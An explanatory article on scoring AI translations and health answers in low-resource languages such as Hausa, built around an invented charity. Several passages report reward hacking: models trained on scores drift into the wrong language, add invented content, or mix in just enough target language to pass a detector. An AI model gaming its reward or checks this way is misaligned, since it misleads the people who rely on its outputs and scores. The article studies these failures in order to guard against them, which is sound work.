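The correction adjusts the spread of scores as well as their average. COMET's agreement with the known quality of individual translations in all nine languages rose from 0.42 to 0.48 (Kendall's τ), but CometKiwi's rose by only 0.01. For each language, the correction requires a set of good translations and speakers to check the inserted errors.

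### Putting human raters on the same scale

Human ratings have a similar problem. If Hausa raters give an average of 80 and Swahili raters give 70, the Hausa outputs may be better, or the Hausa raters may be more generous. Comparing scorers with human ratings in each language can't show which scores are fair unless the ratings are comparable across languages.

*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (2022) proposed a 1-to-5 rating scale called XSTS, which focuses on whether a translation keeps the meaning, and a shared calibration set to make scores comparable across languages. All raters score this set in addition to translations in their own language pair. Each item pairs a machine translation into English with a correct English version, so raters of every language can judge it.

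In an invented example, all raters together average 3.6 on the calibration set, but the Hausa raters average 3.9 and the Swahili raters 3.3. The simplest adjustment subtracts 0.3 from the Hausa ratings and adds 0.3 to the Swahili ones. If the Hausa translation system has a raw average of 4.0 and the Swahili system 3.6, their adjusted averages are 3.7 and 3.9, so the Swahili system now scores higher.

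*No Language Left Behind* (2022), Meta's project to translate between 200 languages, drew its calibration sets from 1,000 sentence pairs of varying quality. *IndicTrans2* (2023) used only 50 of these pairs to compare translations into Indian languages, and applied a moderated adjustment to deal with extreme corrections. A small team could manage a set of that size.

The method assumes that people who score English sentences generously are equally generous in their own language. The 2022 paper reports that calibrated scores match the researchers' expectations and automatic scores more closely. That is weak support, because automatic scores can have language biases of their own.

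The charity could use a shared English set to compare its nurses with the partner's, but not to correct the reward model. The set works for nurses because a person applies much the same standards when rating English as when rating another language. A reward model may score answers of the same quality differently depending on the language, so its scores for English sentences can't show how it scores Hausa. To measure that, the charity would need Hausa answers of known quality.

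### Adding a margin of error to each score

With a pass threshold of 66, a score of 67 passes and a score of 65 fails, even if the scorer is often wrong by 20 points. Conformal prediction turns a score into a range that should contain the human rating a chosen share of the time. Zerva and Martins (2023), in *Conformalizing Machine Translation Evaluation*, applied it to translation metrics that use a reference translation. Their human ratings were direct assessments, standardised for each annotator.

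The method starts with a calibration set of items that people have rated. For each item, the scorer supplies a predicted rating ŷ and an estimate δ of its own uncertainty. If y is the human rating, the scaled error is

e = |y − ŷ| / δ

For a 90% range with 99 items, the user sorts the errors and takes the 90th smallest, called q. The range for a new item is ŷ − qδ to ŷ + qδ. Zerva and Martins also tested a version whose range can extend further on one side than the other.

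If q is 2 and the LLM judge predicts 80 with an uncertainty of 5, the range is 70 to 90. With an uncertainty of 15, the range is 50 to 100, because the scale stops at 100. A charity that wants ratings of at least 66 could send the answer with the narrow range and have a nurse check the other.

The scorer doesn't have to be good for this to work, since larger errors make the range wider. But the calibration items and the new items must be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of material. Ranges calibrated on English answers therefore carry no guarantee for Hausa answers. *Evaluating Machine Translation Quality with Conformal Predictive Distributions* (Giovannotti, 2023) tested a related method on six language pairs and confirmed that it needs exchangeability to perform at its best.

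Ranges calibrated on pooled languages can be right 90% of the time overall and still be much less reliable for one language. If 90% of the items are English and 10% are Hausa, the ranges could contain the human rating for 94% of the English items but only 54% of the Hausa ones. The charity would therefore have to calibrate on Hausa ratings alone. Disagreement between its nurses would widen the ranges, because each range has to cover an individual nurse's rating and not just the answer's true quality.

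### Deciding whether a translation is free of errors

In 2026, WMT added a task in which participants had to decide, yes or no, whether someone could publish a translation without further checks. A translation counted as error-free if human raters gave it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors. The organisers warned that this threshold depends on how people rate and calibrate scores, so participants should not apply it to scores from other sources without checking. The same caution applies to the partner's English threshold.

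The task measured success by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of error-free translations a scorer accepts, FP the faulty ones it accepts, TN the faulty ones it rejects and FN the error-free ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 100 of 1,000 translations are error-free. A scorer that rejects everything is right 90% of the time but useless, and by convention its MCC is 0. The organisers included such a scorer as a baseline. Another scorer accepts 80 translations, of which 50 are error-free. It is right 92% of the time, only two percentage points more, but its MCC is 0.52.

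MCC doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of mistake, since swapping FP and FN leaves the result unchanged. In this example, 30 of the 80 accepted translations contain errors. If the scorer had instead accepted 50 faulty translations and rejected 30 good ones, half of the accepted translations would be faulty, but the MCC would still be 0.52. Sending a dangerous health answer is much worse than holding back a good one, so the charity needs to report the two error rates separately.

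Garland and Berger had to choose a threshold before they knew how the new human ratings would differ from earlier ones. They looked for a scorer whose MCC stayed fairly high over a wide range of thresholds, even if its best MCC was slightly lower than another scorer's. This approach is sensible for anyone whose threshold might be a few points off. But they checked it on human ratings of translations into Chinese and German, and a range of thresholds that works for those languages may not work for Northern Sámi.

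*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an entry that needs no numerical threshold for this task. It uses GPT-4.1 mini to look for errors and accepts a translation if no errors remain after its checks. The rule is the same in every language, but if the model misses more errors in Northern Sámi than in German, the entry will accept more faulty Northern Sámi translations, just as a scorer with inflated scores would.

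### Setting a threshold from Hausa ratings

The charity doesn't need an English threshold, because its nurses have already judged 160 Hausa answers safe and 40 unsafe. It can set the threshold from the unsafe ones. Suppose it accepts only answers that score above the second-highest of the 40 unsafe scores. If a new unsafe answer is exchangeable with those 40, it is equally likely to take any of the 41 places in the combined ranking, and it passes only if it takes one of the top two. The probability is

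2 / 41 = 4.9%

This is an average over all the sets of 40 unsafe answers the charity might have collected. For about one set in twenty, the true rate would exceed 11%. Several of the answers also share a question, which makes the estimate less certain. Accepting only answers above the highest unsafe score would halve the average risk, but a single mistaken rating could then set the threshold.

The charity tries this with its LLM judge, averaging five scores per answer to reduce ties. The threshold is 84, and 56 of the 160 safe answers score above it (invented numbers). The assistant could send about a third of its safe answers without a check, and the nurses would have to read the rest along with nearly all the unsafe ones. Lowering the threshold to 75 would save the nurses time because the judge would accept 96 of the safe answers, but it would also accept 6 of the 40 unsafe ones, which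 is too many for advice about sick children.

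## Training a model on the scores

Only about a third of the assistant's safe answers clear the charity's threshold, so the charity wants it to write better ones. The charity could train it to score higher, as developers of larger models do. But a scorer that works well enough for measurement can fail as a training target, because training pushes the assistant toward outputs that the scorer overrates.

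### How selection finds a scorer's mistakes

Suppose the assistant writes six answers to the question about the sugar-and-salt drink, in this order (invented numbers):

| Answer | Nurse | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct recipe, very brief | 70 | 0.9 |
| 2. Recipe without the amount of water | 30 | −0.4 |
| 3. Correct recipe in clear steps | 90 | 1.6 |
| 4. General advice to drink more | 40 | 0.1 |
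| 5. Correct recipe, awkward wording | 60 | 0.5 |
| 6. Sugar and salt swapped, polished and detailed | 5 | 2.2 |

The reward model ranks the first five answers perfectly but overrates the sixth. It gets 10 of the 15 pairs right, or 67%, which is close to its 70% on the nurses' pairs. When it chooses an answer to send from the first two, it picks one that the nurse rated 70. From the first five it picks the one rated 90, and from all six it picks the sixth, which is dangerous. The reward model's score for the chosen answer rises each time, from 0.9 to 1.6 to 2.2.

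Such mistakes can be too rare to show up in a test. If the scorer overrates 1% of answers in this way and ranks the rest perfectly, only about 2% of pairs include one overrated answer, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%. But the chance that a group of eight answers contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99⁸ = 7.7%

If the assistant then learned to write exactly like the selected answers, 7.7% of its next answers would be bad. A second round of selection would raise the share to 47%, and a third round would raise it to 99%. Real training changes the model more gradually, but the effect compounds in the same way. Over-optimisation means training on a score until the score rises while real quality falls.

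An imperfect scorer doesn't always lead to this. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, weak reward models improved average output. The outcome depends on what the scorer overrates and how strongly training pushes the model towards it.

### Quality estimation as a reward

Translation researchers ran into the problem early. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used QE models from 2021 and 2022 to train two translation models, one based on Llama-2-7B and the other on Meta's NLLB-200-1.3B. In each round, the translation model generated eight translations of each of 1,024 sentences and was then trained on the translation of each sentence that the QE model scored highest.

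The experiments paired English with Chinese and German, and also included a "low-resource" group, English–Ukrainian and Ukrainian–Czech. All of these languages have plenty of digital text. The label refers to the smaller amount of data used for that group, such as 200,000 translated sentence pairs for the initial training instead of 2 million.

The researchers tracked quality with BLEURT, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. With their main QE model, the reward rose while BLEURT fell in three of four settings. The QE model had overrated translations that were the wrong length or in the wrong language. A correct English translation of a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky scored 2.84, while a version that added five invented drinking rules scored 5.60 and a German version scored 4.58. These errors were rare early in training and surged later.

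NLLB suffered most, in the smaller-data group. The table shows its BLEURT scores.

| Direction | Before | Trained on QE scores | With a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 |

For the results in the last column, a program checked each translation's length relative to its source and identified its language, and training never selected a translation that failed either check. With this penalty, quality rose in all four directions. Llama-2 improved by about 11 points in the same group with or without the penalty, so over-optimisation doesn't always happen without it.

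Professional translators also compared the penalised Llama-2 model with its earlier version. They judged the penalised model's translations better or equally good in 92.5% of cases from English into Chinese and 87.3% in the other direction. The smaller-data group had no human check.

The method is attractive for a language with few translations because it improved Llama-2 using only about 10,000 untranslated sentences, while further training on up to 3 million sentence pairs from the web brought no consistent gain. But the penalty covers only faults that a program can find, so a Hausa recipe with the sugar and salt swapped would pass both checks. He and colleagues warn that the penalty misses hallucinations and that language identifiers are unreliable for very low-resource languages.

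### What later systems did differently

The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how Google's translation team trained its models on scores from five sources at once: a QE model, a model that marks errors, chrF, an LLM judge of naturalness and a general reward model. Combining the scores reduces the reward for a translation that one scorer overrates, provided the others don't share the mistake. Some of them might, since the QE model and the error-marking model both learned from human ratings of translations.

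Professional translators marked errors in the translations, and lower scores are better. Compared with Gemma 3, the model Google started from, the largest TranslateGemma improved from 5.2 to 4.2 in Swahili and from 4.7 to 3.1 in Marathi. Japanese to English worsened from 11.6 to 13.4 because the new model mistranslated more names. TranslateGemma also went through a stage of ordinary training on translations, so these changes can't be attributed to the scorers alone.

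Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues (2026) report in *North Small Translate* that training Cohere's model on a single LLM judge's scores improved adequacy but made a few low-resource languages worse, which they attribute to the judge's weakness in those languages. The damage barely showed in the average over 14 languages, which fell from 80.1 to 80.0. A short final stage of training on pairs of better and worse outputs, aimed at the problem languages and some other weaknesses, raised the average to 81.8. An LLM judge also produced these averages, so they can't show whether speakers would agree that the problem is fixed.

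### Keep the training scorer out of the evaluation

A model trained on a scorer usually gets high scores from it. Some translation systems at WMT25 had been trained on automatic metrics. To check how this affected the metrics' agreement with human judgments, Lavie and colleagues recalculated system-level agreement using only systems unlikely to have been trained this way, mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

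| Scorer | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned to metrics |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

The metrics that developers are most likely to train on improved, while chrF and GPT-4.1 barely changed. The excluded systems may have differed in other ways too, but this pattern is what one would expect if tuning had inflated scores. The organisers advise against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

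Wang, Meng and Zhou (2025) show in *ExTrans* how widely two evaluations can differ. They trained an English-to-Chinese literary translation model with two quality rewards, one from CometKiwi and one from a DeepSeek judge that compared each translation with a stronger model's version. They also trained versions without one of these rewards.

| Quality reward in training | CometKiwi score | GPT-4o grade out of 100 |
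|---|---|---|
| None yet | 71.5 | 66.7 |
| Both | 74.2 | 82.3 |
| CometKiwi only | 76.8 | 76.9 |
| DeepSeek judge only | 60.3 | 82.4 |

CometKiwi scored the model much lower after training on the DeepSeek judge alone than before, while GPT-4o graded it higher than ever. Each evaluator gave higher scores to models trained on a similar scorer, even though GPT-4o and DeepSeek come from different companies. The human evaluation didn't include the versions with one reward left out, so it can't show which evaluator was right.

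The scorer used for evaluation should therefore be a different kind of scorer from the one used in training. In He and colleagues' worst case, BLEURT fell by 18 points but COMET rose from 71.2 to 73.6. COMET and the QE model were similar enough that both may have overrated translations into the wrong language.

Training would also invalidate the charity's threshold, which holds only if new unsafe answers come from the same mix as the 40 used to set it. If the assistant were trained on the LLM judge's scores, more of its unsafe answers would be ones the judge overrates, and far more than 5% of them could pass.

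### Rewarding quality in one language only

One way to avoid a scorer's mistakes in a language is to train without its scores there. *ExTrans* also describes a multilingual version covering 11 languages and 90 translation directions. Only English-to-Chinese translations earned a reward for quality. In the other 89 directions, which had just 50 training examples each, a program checked the output's format and language and gave no reward if either was wrong.

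Translation improved in nearly all the directions tested. The average grade from GPT-4o rose from 48.1 to 61.3 for English to Arabic and from 32.8 to 37.8 for English to Czech, though OpenAI's o1-preview got 77.7 for Czech. The skill seems to transfer, but none of the 11 languages is low-resource. All of these results are also automatic scores, and CometKiwi was again both a reward and a measure. No version was trained on quality scores in every direction, so the results don't show how much the restriction reduced translation quality.

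Transfer may be weaker for the languages the charity needs. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained models on reasoning tasks in one language and tested them in others. Training in French raised scores on French tasks by 25.6 points, and training in Spanish came within a point of that gain. For Swahili and Telugu, training in the language itself had a larger advantage over training in another language.

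The charity could copy the design by rewarding good health answers in English and checking only the language of Hausa ones. The assistant then couldn't learn to exploit Hausa errors that are scored too highly. But the training wouldn't penalise a wrong dose in Hausa either, so the nurses would still have to test whether better English answers led to better Hausa ones.

### Preference training for chat models

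The charity would learn most from an experiment in which a chat model is trained on a reward model's scores in a low-resource language and speakers judge whether its answers improve. Published tests of this kind seem to be very rare. The closest is a Norwegian experiment in *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025), in which speakers judged only fluency.

A model already trained on plenty of Norwegian text learned the chat format from 1,000 English conversations. It then wrote eight answers to each Norwegian prompt and was trained on scores from an LLM judge that is not fluent in Norwegian. Five native speakers compared the result with the same base model trained on machine-translated answers, and preferred the judge-trained model's writing in 67.5% of pairs.

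The judge's poor Norwegian did little harm because the model trained only on text it had written itself. That is encouraging for Hausa, if a base model with good Hausa exists. But the judge also had a human-written English answer to each prompt as a guide, which the charity wouldn't have for most questions. Norwegian also has far more digital text than Hausa. And a fluent answer can still be wrong, for example by recommending six spoonfuls of salt.

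Many teams use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. *CroCo* (2026) uses an English-trained reward model to rank a model's own answers and build such pairs. It only compares answers within a language, so adding a constant to every Hausa score would do no harm, but mistakes about which Hausa answer is better would. *CAPO* (2025) tries to limit the effect of such mistakes by giving less weight to pairs with nearly equal scores, where a reward model is more likely to be wrong. That wouldn't help with the swapped recipe in the first table, because it wins by a wide margin.

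An Indian study shows that training a model on a good judge's scores can make it much worse at some tasks. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) trained a judge on preference data that was 72% Indic, then used the judge to train a model covering English and eight Indian languages. The judge agreed with held-out preferences 82% of the time and beat a much larger judge on two benchmarks. After 20 training steps, the model's instruction following on one Indic test improved from 60.0 to 64.0 at best. But on questions with short answers drawn from an Indic passage, its F1 fell from 50.4 to below 20.

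Long answers lower F1, but they don't explain all of this. The later test accepted the expected words anywhere in an answer, and fewer than 4% of answers contained them. The researchers suspect that the judge favoured elaborate answers over short quotations, though they didn't test this. The training already included a common safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the original model:

objective = reward − β × distance from the original model

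A larger β holds the model closer to where it started, at the cost of learning less. In this case the penalty wasn't enough.

### Gaining reward by switching language

Zhou and colleagues suggest in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* that a model could raise its reward by changing language, since reward models score the same content differently in different languages. They didn't train a model to find out. The mechanism is easy to see in methods that compare each answer's reward with the average for its group. Suppose the assistant writes four equally good answers to a Hausa question (invented numbers):

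| Answer | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Hausa | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| Hausa | 1.0 | 0 |
| English | 1.6 | +0.6 |

Training makes answers with a positive difference more likely, so here it reinforces only the English answer. If all four answers were in Hausa, a constant added to Hausa scores would not change the differences.

Researchers have observed translation models doing this. The QE model in He and colleagues' study gave the German whisky heading a higher reward than the correct English one, and translations into the wrong language then became more common during training. The evidence for chat models is less direct. Raj and colleagues trained an earlier version of their model on mathematics, multiple-choice questions, structured data and office tasks, with no reward for using the right language. On questions about Indic passages, the share of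 answers in English rose from 8.7% to 91.7%.

They also compared answers to the same prompt during training. Those in Latin script received 0.168 more reward on average, nearly all of it on structured data and office tasks, where a correct answer can consist of English field names. The gap in mathematics was close to zero. The answers may also have differed in correctness, and including very short answers cut the overall gap to 0.066, so this association doesn't prove that the higher reward caused the model to switch scripts.

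Those rewards came from task graders, not from a reward model trained on preferences. The model also moved towards English, while the score shifts that Zhou and colleagues found would mostly reward moving away from it. So as far as published work shows, nobody has tested their conjecture about preference-trained reward models. The charity's reward model usually scored good Hausa answers lower than their English versions, so training is more likely to move this assistant towards English than away from it.

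Adding a reward for the right language helps, but it can also make a model answer in the wrong one. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites a small model that stopped using the right language when training rewarded only accuracy. A language reward fixed this without lowering accuracy. Raj and colleagues found that training with only Indic data and an Indic language reward made the model answer English questions in Indic scripts, so they mixed English examples back in. Even with those examples, the share of answers in the right script on one test fell from 95.1% to 84.6%.

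A model can also learn to pass the check without doing what its designers wanted. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) describes a model that reasoned largely in English and Chinese but added enough of the target language to pass a detector. This is another reason to check each sentence separately.

*Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization* (2026) adjusts the reward instead. It uses translated examples to measure how similarity scores behave for each pair of languages, and corrects for the difference during training. This can reduce an unearned advantage for one language, but how well the correction works depends on the quality of the translations.

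### What to watch during training

The clearest warning sign is a rising score without a matching rise in human ratings. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists this divergence among its diagnostics and describes models that earn reward with long answers of little substance. Programs can track length, repetition and language at every step with almost no extra compute. A separate scorer can also help, as long as it isn't closely related to the one used in training.

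A rise in a test score can also mislead. In Raj and colleagues' first run, the mathematics score rose by about 35 points, but 95% of the gain came from the model putting its final answer in the expected box more often. The boxed answers were hardly more accurate than before. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends training a second copy on random rewards. If that copy improves as much, the scorer's judgements didn't cause the improvement.

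There seems to be no established interval for review by speakers, so the charity works one out from the faults it needs to catch. If 5% of answers have a serious fault, the chance that 60 random answers include at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ = 95%

Reviewing 60 answers takes five hours at five minutes each, the time PARIKSHA's raters needed per item. The nurses can manage five such reviews, one before training and one after each quarter of the run. Errors can surge late in the run, so the charity brings the next review forward if an automatic check changes sharply. At each review, the nurses also read the 20 highest-scoring answers, because overrated answers are concentrated there. They don't know which version of the assistant wrote each answer.

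The charity tries this with the reward model, on a copy of the assistant that no parent can use (invented results):

| Share of training done | Average score | Median length in words | Not in Hausa | Safe answers out of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4 | 80 | 1% | 48 |
| 25% | 0.9 | 90 | 1% | 51 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 150 | 4% | 46 |
| 75% | 2.3 | 230 | 21% | 30 |

The drop from 51 safe answers to 46 could easily be chance, since two samples of this size can differ by eight or nine answers through chance alone. But by the halfway point the answers are also two-thirds longer and four times as many are in the wrong language, which is reason enough to stop there. By the third quarter the nurses' ratings clearly show the damage, while the average score is at its highest. The charity could go back to the version from the 25% mark, but 51 safe answers against 48 is not good evidence that this version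 is better than the untrained assistant.

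## What to do when a scorer is unreliable

Neither of the charity's main scorers is good enough to use alone. The reward model often misses a wrong dose in Hausa, and the LLM judge's threshold holds back about two-thirds of the safe answers. It makes sense to try the cheap remedies first.

### Translating the answer into English

If a scorer works well in English, a team can machine-translate the question and answer into English and score the translations. It takes less work to leave the answer in Hausa and write only the judge's instructions in English. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared English instructions with translated ones for languages including Spanish and Basque, and found the English ones sufficient and often better. Basque has far less digital text than Spanish, so the result is mildly encouraging for Hausa. Using English instructions doesn't help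 with reward models, which usually take no instructions.

Translating the answer itself could improve accuracy more. In *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, GPT-4.1 Mini picked the better answer 78.8% of the time in English and 72.8% in Chinese, while a DeepSeek judge did so 90.5% and 87.8% of the time. A flawless translation from Chinese into English would therefore raise accuracy by about six points for GPT-4.1 Mini and three for the DeepSeek judge. For Hausa, both the possible gain and the risk of a bad translation are probably larger.

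*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) tested this step with an LLM judge, which scored answers both in the original language and in English translation. For languages with plenty of text, the two sets of scores usually had nearly the same distribution. They differed slightly more in Zulu, the language with the least text, and the paper suggests that translation lost some information. But both sets came from the same judge, so without human ratings, the Zulu result could equally mean that the judge reads Zulu badly and the English scores are more accurate. Similar distributions can also hide changes to individual scores. If translation raised one answer's score from 2 to 4 and lowered another's from 4 to 2, the distributions would match exactly.

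There seem to be no published tests of translate-then-score with reward models, so the charity has to rely on its own. Its main worry is that the translation system will correct errors in the Hausa answer. The system was trained on many correct recipes for the sugar-and-salt drink, so it might turn six teaspoons of salt into half a teaspoon. The scorer would then rightly give the English text a high score, but the parent would receive the Hausa text with the dangerous amount. Translation can also hide clumsy grammar or an unfamiliar dialect, and an answer written in English instead of Hausa would pass through unchanged. Good answers can also get low scores, for example if the system misses a "kada" ("don't") and turns a warning into advice.

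The charity runs its 20 Hausa pairs with changed doses or swapped amounts through an automatic translator, and a nurse checks whether each error is still there. In 17 pairs it is (an invented result). In the charity's earlier English test, where every error was intact, the reward model preferred the correct answer in 19 of 20 pairs, or 95%. It should do about as well on these 17. In the other three, the two answers now say the same thing in English, and the reward model can only guess. Its expected accuracy over all the pairs is

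0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.88

That is much better than the 65% it reached in Hausa. By the same formula, translating would still be slightly better if only 40% of the errors survived. But accuracy on pairs understates the danger when the charity uses the scores to hold back bad answers. In the three repaired pairs, the dangerous answer looks safe in English, so no threshold can block it without also blocking good answers. A program could compare the numbers in the Hausa and English texts, which would reveal a dose that the translation had corrected but not a repaired swap, because a swap leaves the same numbers in both texts.

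### Giving the scorer examples

The charity already gives its LLM judge five rated Hausa answers, because the judges that Li and colleagues tested did significantly worse without examples. A trained reward model can also take examples as input, because it is built on a language model.

Ghosal, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *RELIC*, tried this with two English-centred reward models from 2024 in four Indian languages: Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and the better-resourced Odia. The models' initial scoring was poor. For a question about how to hotwire a car, one model scored the unsafe Bodo answer higher (−2.45) than the safe one (−3.64), although it ranked the English and Hindi versions correctly.

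RELIC takes its examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali. A small search model, called a retriever, turns each text into a vector and looks for examples whose vectors are similar to that of the answer being scored. It learns which examples are useful from answers that people have labelled good or bad. For a labelled answer in Santali, the training works like this:

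1. The retriever finds the 25 nearest good answers and the 25 nearest bad ones in a related language, which make 625 possible good–bad pairs.
2. The reward model scores the Santali answer 625 times, each time with a different pair placed before the question.
3. If the Santali answer is good, the most useful pair is the one that gives it the highest score. If the answer is bad, it is the one that gives the lowest.
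4. Training adjusts the retriever so that it ranks that pair first.

The reward model never changes. The table shows the larger reward model's pairwise accuracy on safety questions, with up to eight examples in the prompt.

| | Bodo | Santali | Manipuri | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 54.3% | 43.8% | 47.9% | 62.5% |
| Random examples | 55.4% | 45.9% | 45.4% | 56.5% |
| RELIC | 64.3% | 67.9% | 62.8% | 77.7% |

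Random examples helped little and lowered accuracy in Odia by six points. On a second dataset, picking the most similar examples with an untrained retriever lowered accuracy in Santali from 61.0% to 54.7%. The choice of examples therefore matters a lot. A retriever trained only to find relevant examples, without using other languages, averaged 57.8% over the four languages on the safety questions. Adding either the good–bad pairs or the related languages raised this to about 64%, and adding both raised it to 68.1%.

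I doubt that all of this gain comes from the reward model understanding Santali better. The retriever learned from 1,000 labelled answers in each target language to pick examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones, so it may have partly learned to recognise good answers itself. The two answers in a test pair also get different examples, so the reward model scores them under different prompts, and the arbitrary constant in its scores need not cancel. Ghosal and colleagues compared RELIC only with other ways of choosing examples, not with the obvious alternative of tuning the reward model on the same labels.

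The test questions were also translations from English, which the researchers reviewed by hand. An accuracy of 68% is still too low for a health service. The charity has 200 rated answers, which is too few to train a retriever of this kind. But it can still use contrasting examples by giving its LLM judge a correct recipe and the same recipe with the amounts swapped, each with the nurses' rating. The judge may learn to catch only that mistake, so the charity has to test it on different errors.

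### Giving the scorer a correct answer

A scorer that doesn't know the right amount of salt can look it up if the prompt includes a correct answer. In translation, the equivalent is a reference translation. Two scorers in the WMT25 results of Lavie and colleagues came in versions with and without one:

| Scorer | System level, without | System level, with | Segment level, without | Segment level, with |
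|---|---|---|---|---|
| TASER (OpenAI o3) | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.499 | 0.549 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.681 | 0.727 | 0.524 | 0.539 |

The reference helped both scorers at both levels. Qian, Sindhujan and colleagues (2024) had found larger gains with small open models in *What do Large Language Models Need for Machine Translation Evaluation?* For translations from Nepali into English, adding a reference raised OpenChat 3.5's Spearman correlation with human ratings from 0.38 to 0.59, and the correlation for Sinhala also rose. Those references were corrected machine translations. If people made them by correcting the same translations being scored, any difference between a translation and its reference would point to an error, and an independent reference would help less.

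A poor reference can distort a scorer's results. In the three WMT25 language pairs with poor human references (English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German), chrF and four similar metrics lost about the same amount of system-level agreement. COMET-22, which also uses the source, lost only 0.04. mr7.2.1, which uses no reference, gained 0.16, and that gain must come from the languages and systems involved. The poor references may therefore have hurt chrF more than its drop suggests.

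Good references are hard to get for many languages, and ten of the language pairs in WMT26's translation task had none written or corrected by people. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes how references were built by machine for these ten pairs and six others. Seven models translated 3,277 documents with up to five prompts, QE models scored the translations, and a program picked one translation of each document.

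In the first version, a language identifier flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language. Nine were correct Indonesian that it mistook for Malay, but most of the others were real failures. Of the 198 Kazakh references, 54 were in another language, nearly always Russian. The researchers fixed this by subtracting a penalty from any translation that the identifier placed in the wrong language:

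adjusted score = score − 3 × the identifier's confidence

For one Kazakh document, a fluent Russian translation scored 0.82 and the best Kazakh translation scored 0.71. The language identifier classified the first as Russian with certainty, so the penalty for using the wrong language lowered its score to −2.18, and the Kazakh translation ranked higher. With the penalty, the identifier found no references in the wrong language.

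Kanojia and colleagues then checked the machine-built references using human ratings of 30 translation systems. They ranked the systems by chrF, first with the machine-built references and then with human ones. The first ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.83 with the human ratings and the second 0.82, so the machine-built references were just as useful for ranking systems. This check covered only the six language pairs that had human references, such as English–German and English–Estonian. It did not include Kazakh, Belarusian or Armenian, where most of the wrong-language text had appeared.

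Raters also scored the references. Those the program had taken from GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro scored within about two points of the best systems in the task, while those from smaller open models scored 14 to 17 points worse. The program chose mainly by MetricX-24, which rated TranslateGemma's translations best overall, but people gave the TranslateGemma references an average of only 54 out of 100. If a team lets a weak scorer choose its references, that scorer's mistakes will affect every later score. The team would do better to ask speakers which model translates best and use that model for every reference.

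Machine-built references can also favour the models that wrote them. GPT-5.5 supplied 23% of these references and had the highest chrF score against them, but came eighth in the human ratings.

For health answers, a reference is useful as a list of facts to check. The charity's nurses write answers to the 30 questions that parents ask most and mark which facts an answer must contain, such as half a teaspoon of salt per litre. The LLM judge shouldn't penalise an answer for leaving out anything else. A second nurse checks each reference, since one mistake would affect the scores of every answer to that question.

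Once the charity has an approved answer to a question, it may not need a judge for that question, because the assistant can send the nurses' text. It would then need a judge only for questions that no approved answer fits.

### Combining a few ratings with many scores

Prediction-powered evaluation uses human ratings to measure how wrong the scores are. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) applies it to comparisons between translation systems, but the method can also estimate the average quality of a single assistant.

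Suppose the assistant writes 2,000 answers in a month. The LLM judge scores all of them, with an average of 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 1. The nurses rate 100 of the answers, chosen at random, and their ratings are on average 0.15 lower than the judge's scores for the same answers (invented numbers). The estimate is

mean score on all outputs + mean of (human rating − score) on the rated outputs = 0.80 + (−0.15) = 0.65

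If the judge overrates the answers, the first term is too high and the second is too low by the same amount on average, so the error cancels. This works whatever mistakes the judge makes, as long as the answers people rate are a random sample of the answers being evaluated, so a correction measured on English answers would not work for Hausa. Gao and colleagues average the judge's scores over only the answers people have not rated, which makes little difference when people rate one answer in twenty.

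Uncorrected scores can be misleading. In tests of GEMBA, an LLM judge, 95% confidence intervals based only on its scores contained the true difference between two systems about 30% of the time. Intervals that combined its scores with human ratings contained it close to 95% of the time, and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

A scorer that agrees poorly with people can also make the simple estimate less precise. Suppose the nurses' ratings have a standard deviation of 0.30 and the judge's scores one of 0.20. If the two correlate at 0.6, the differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.24, so averaging the differences is more precise than averaging the ratings. If they correlate at only 0.1, it is 0.34, and the charity would do better to ignore the judge. The solution is to give the scores a weight λ:

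estimate = λ × mean score + mean of (human rating − λ × score)

With λ = 1 this is the formula above, and with λ = 0 the scores drop out. When there are many unrated answers, the best weight is

λ = r × (standard deviation of ratings / standard deviation of scores)

where r is the Pearson correlation between scores and ratings. In the example, λ is 0.9 for a correlation of 0.6 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.1. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate falls by a share of r², so a team needs about r² fewer ratings for the same precision.

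| Correlation with people | Ratings saved | Ratings needed instead of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 108 |
| 0.4 | 16% | 252 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 297 |

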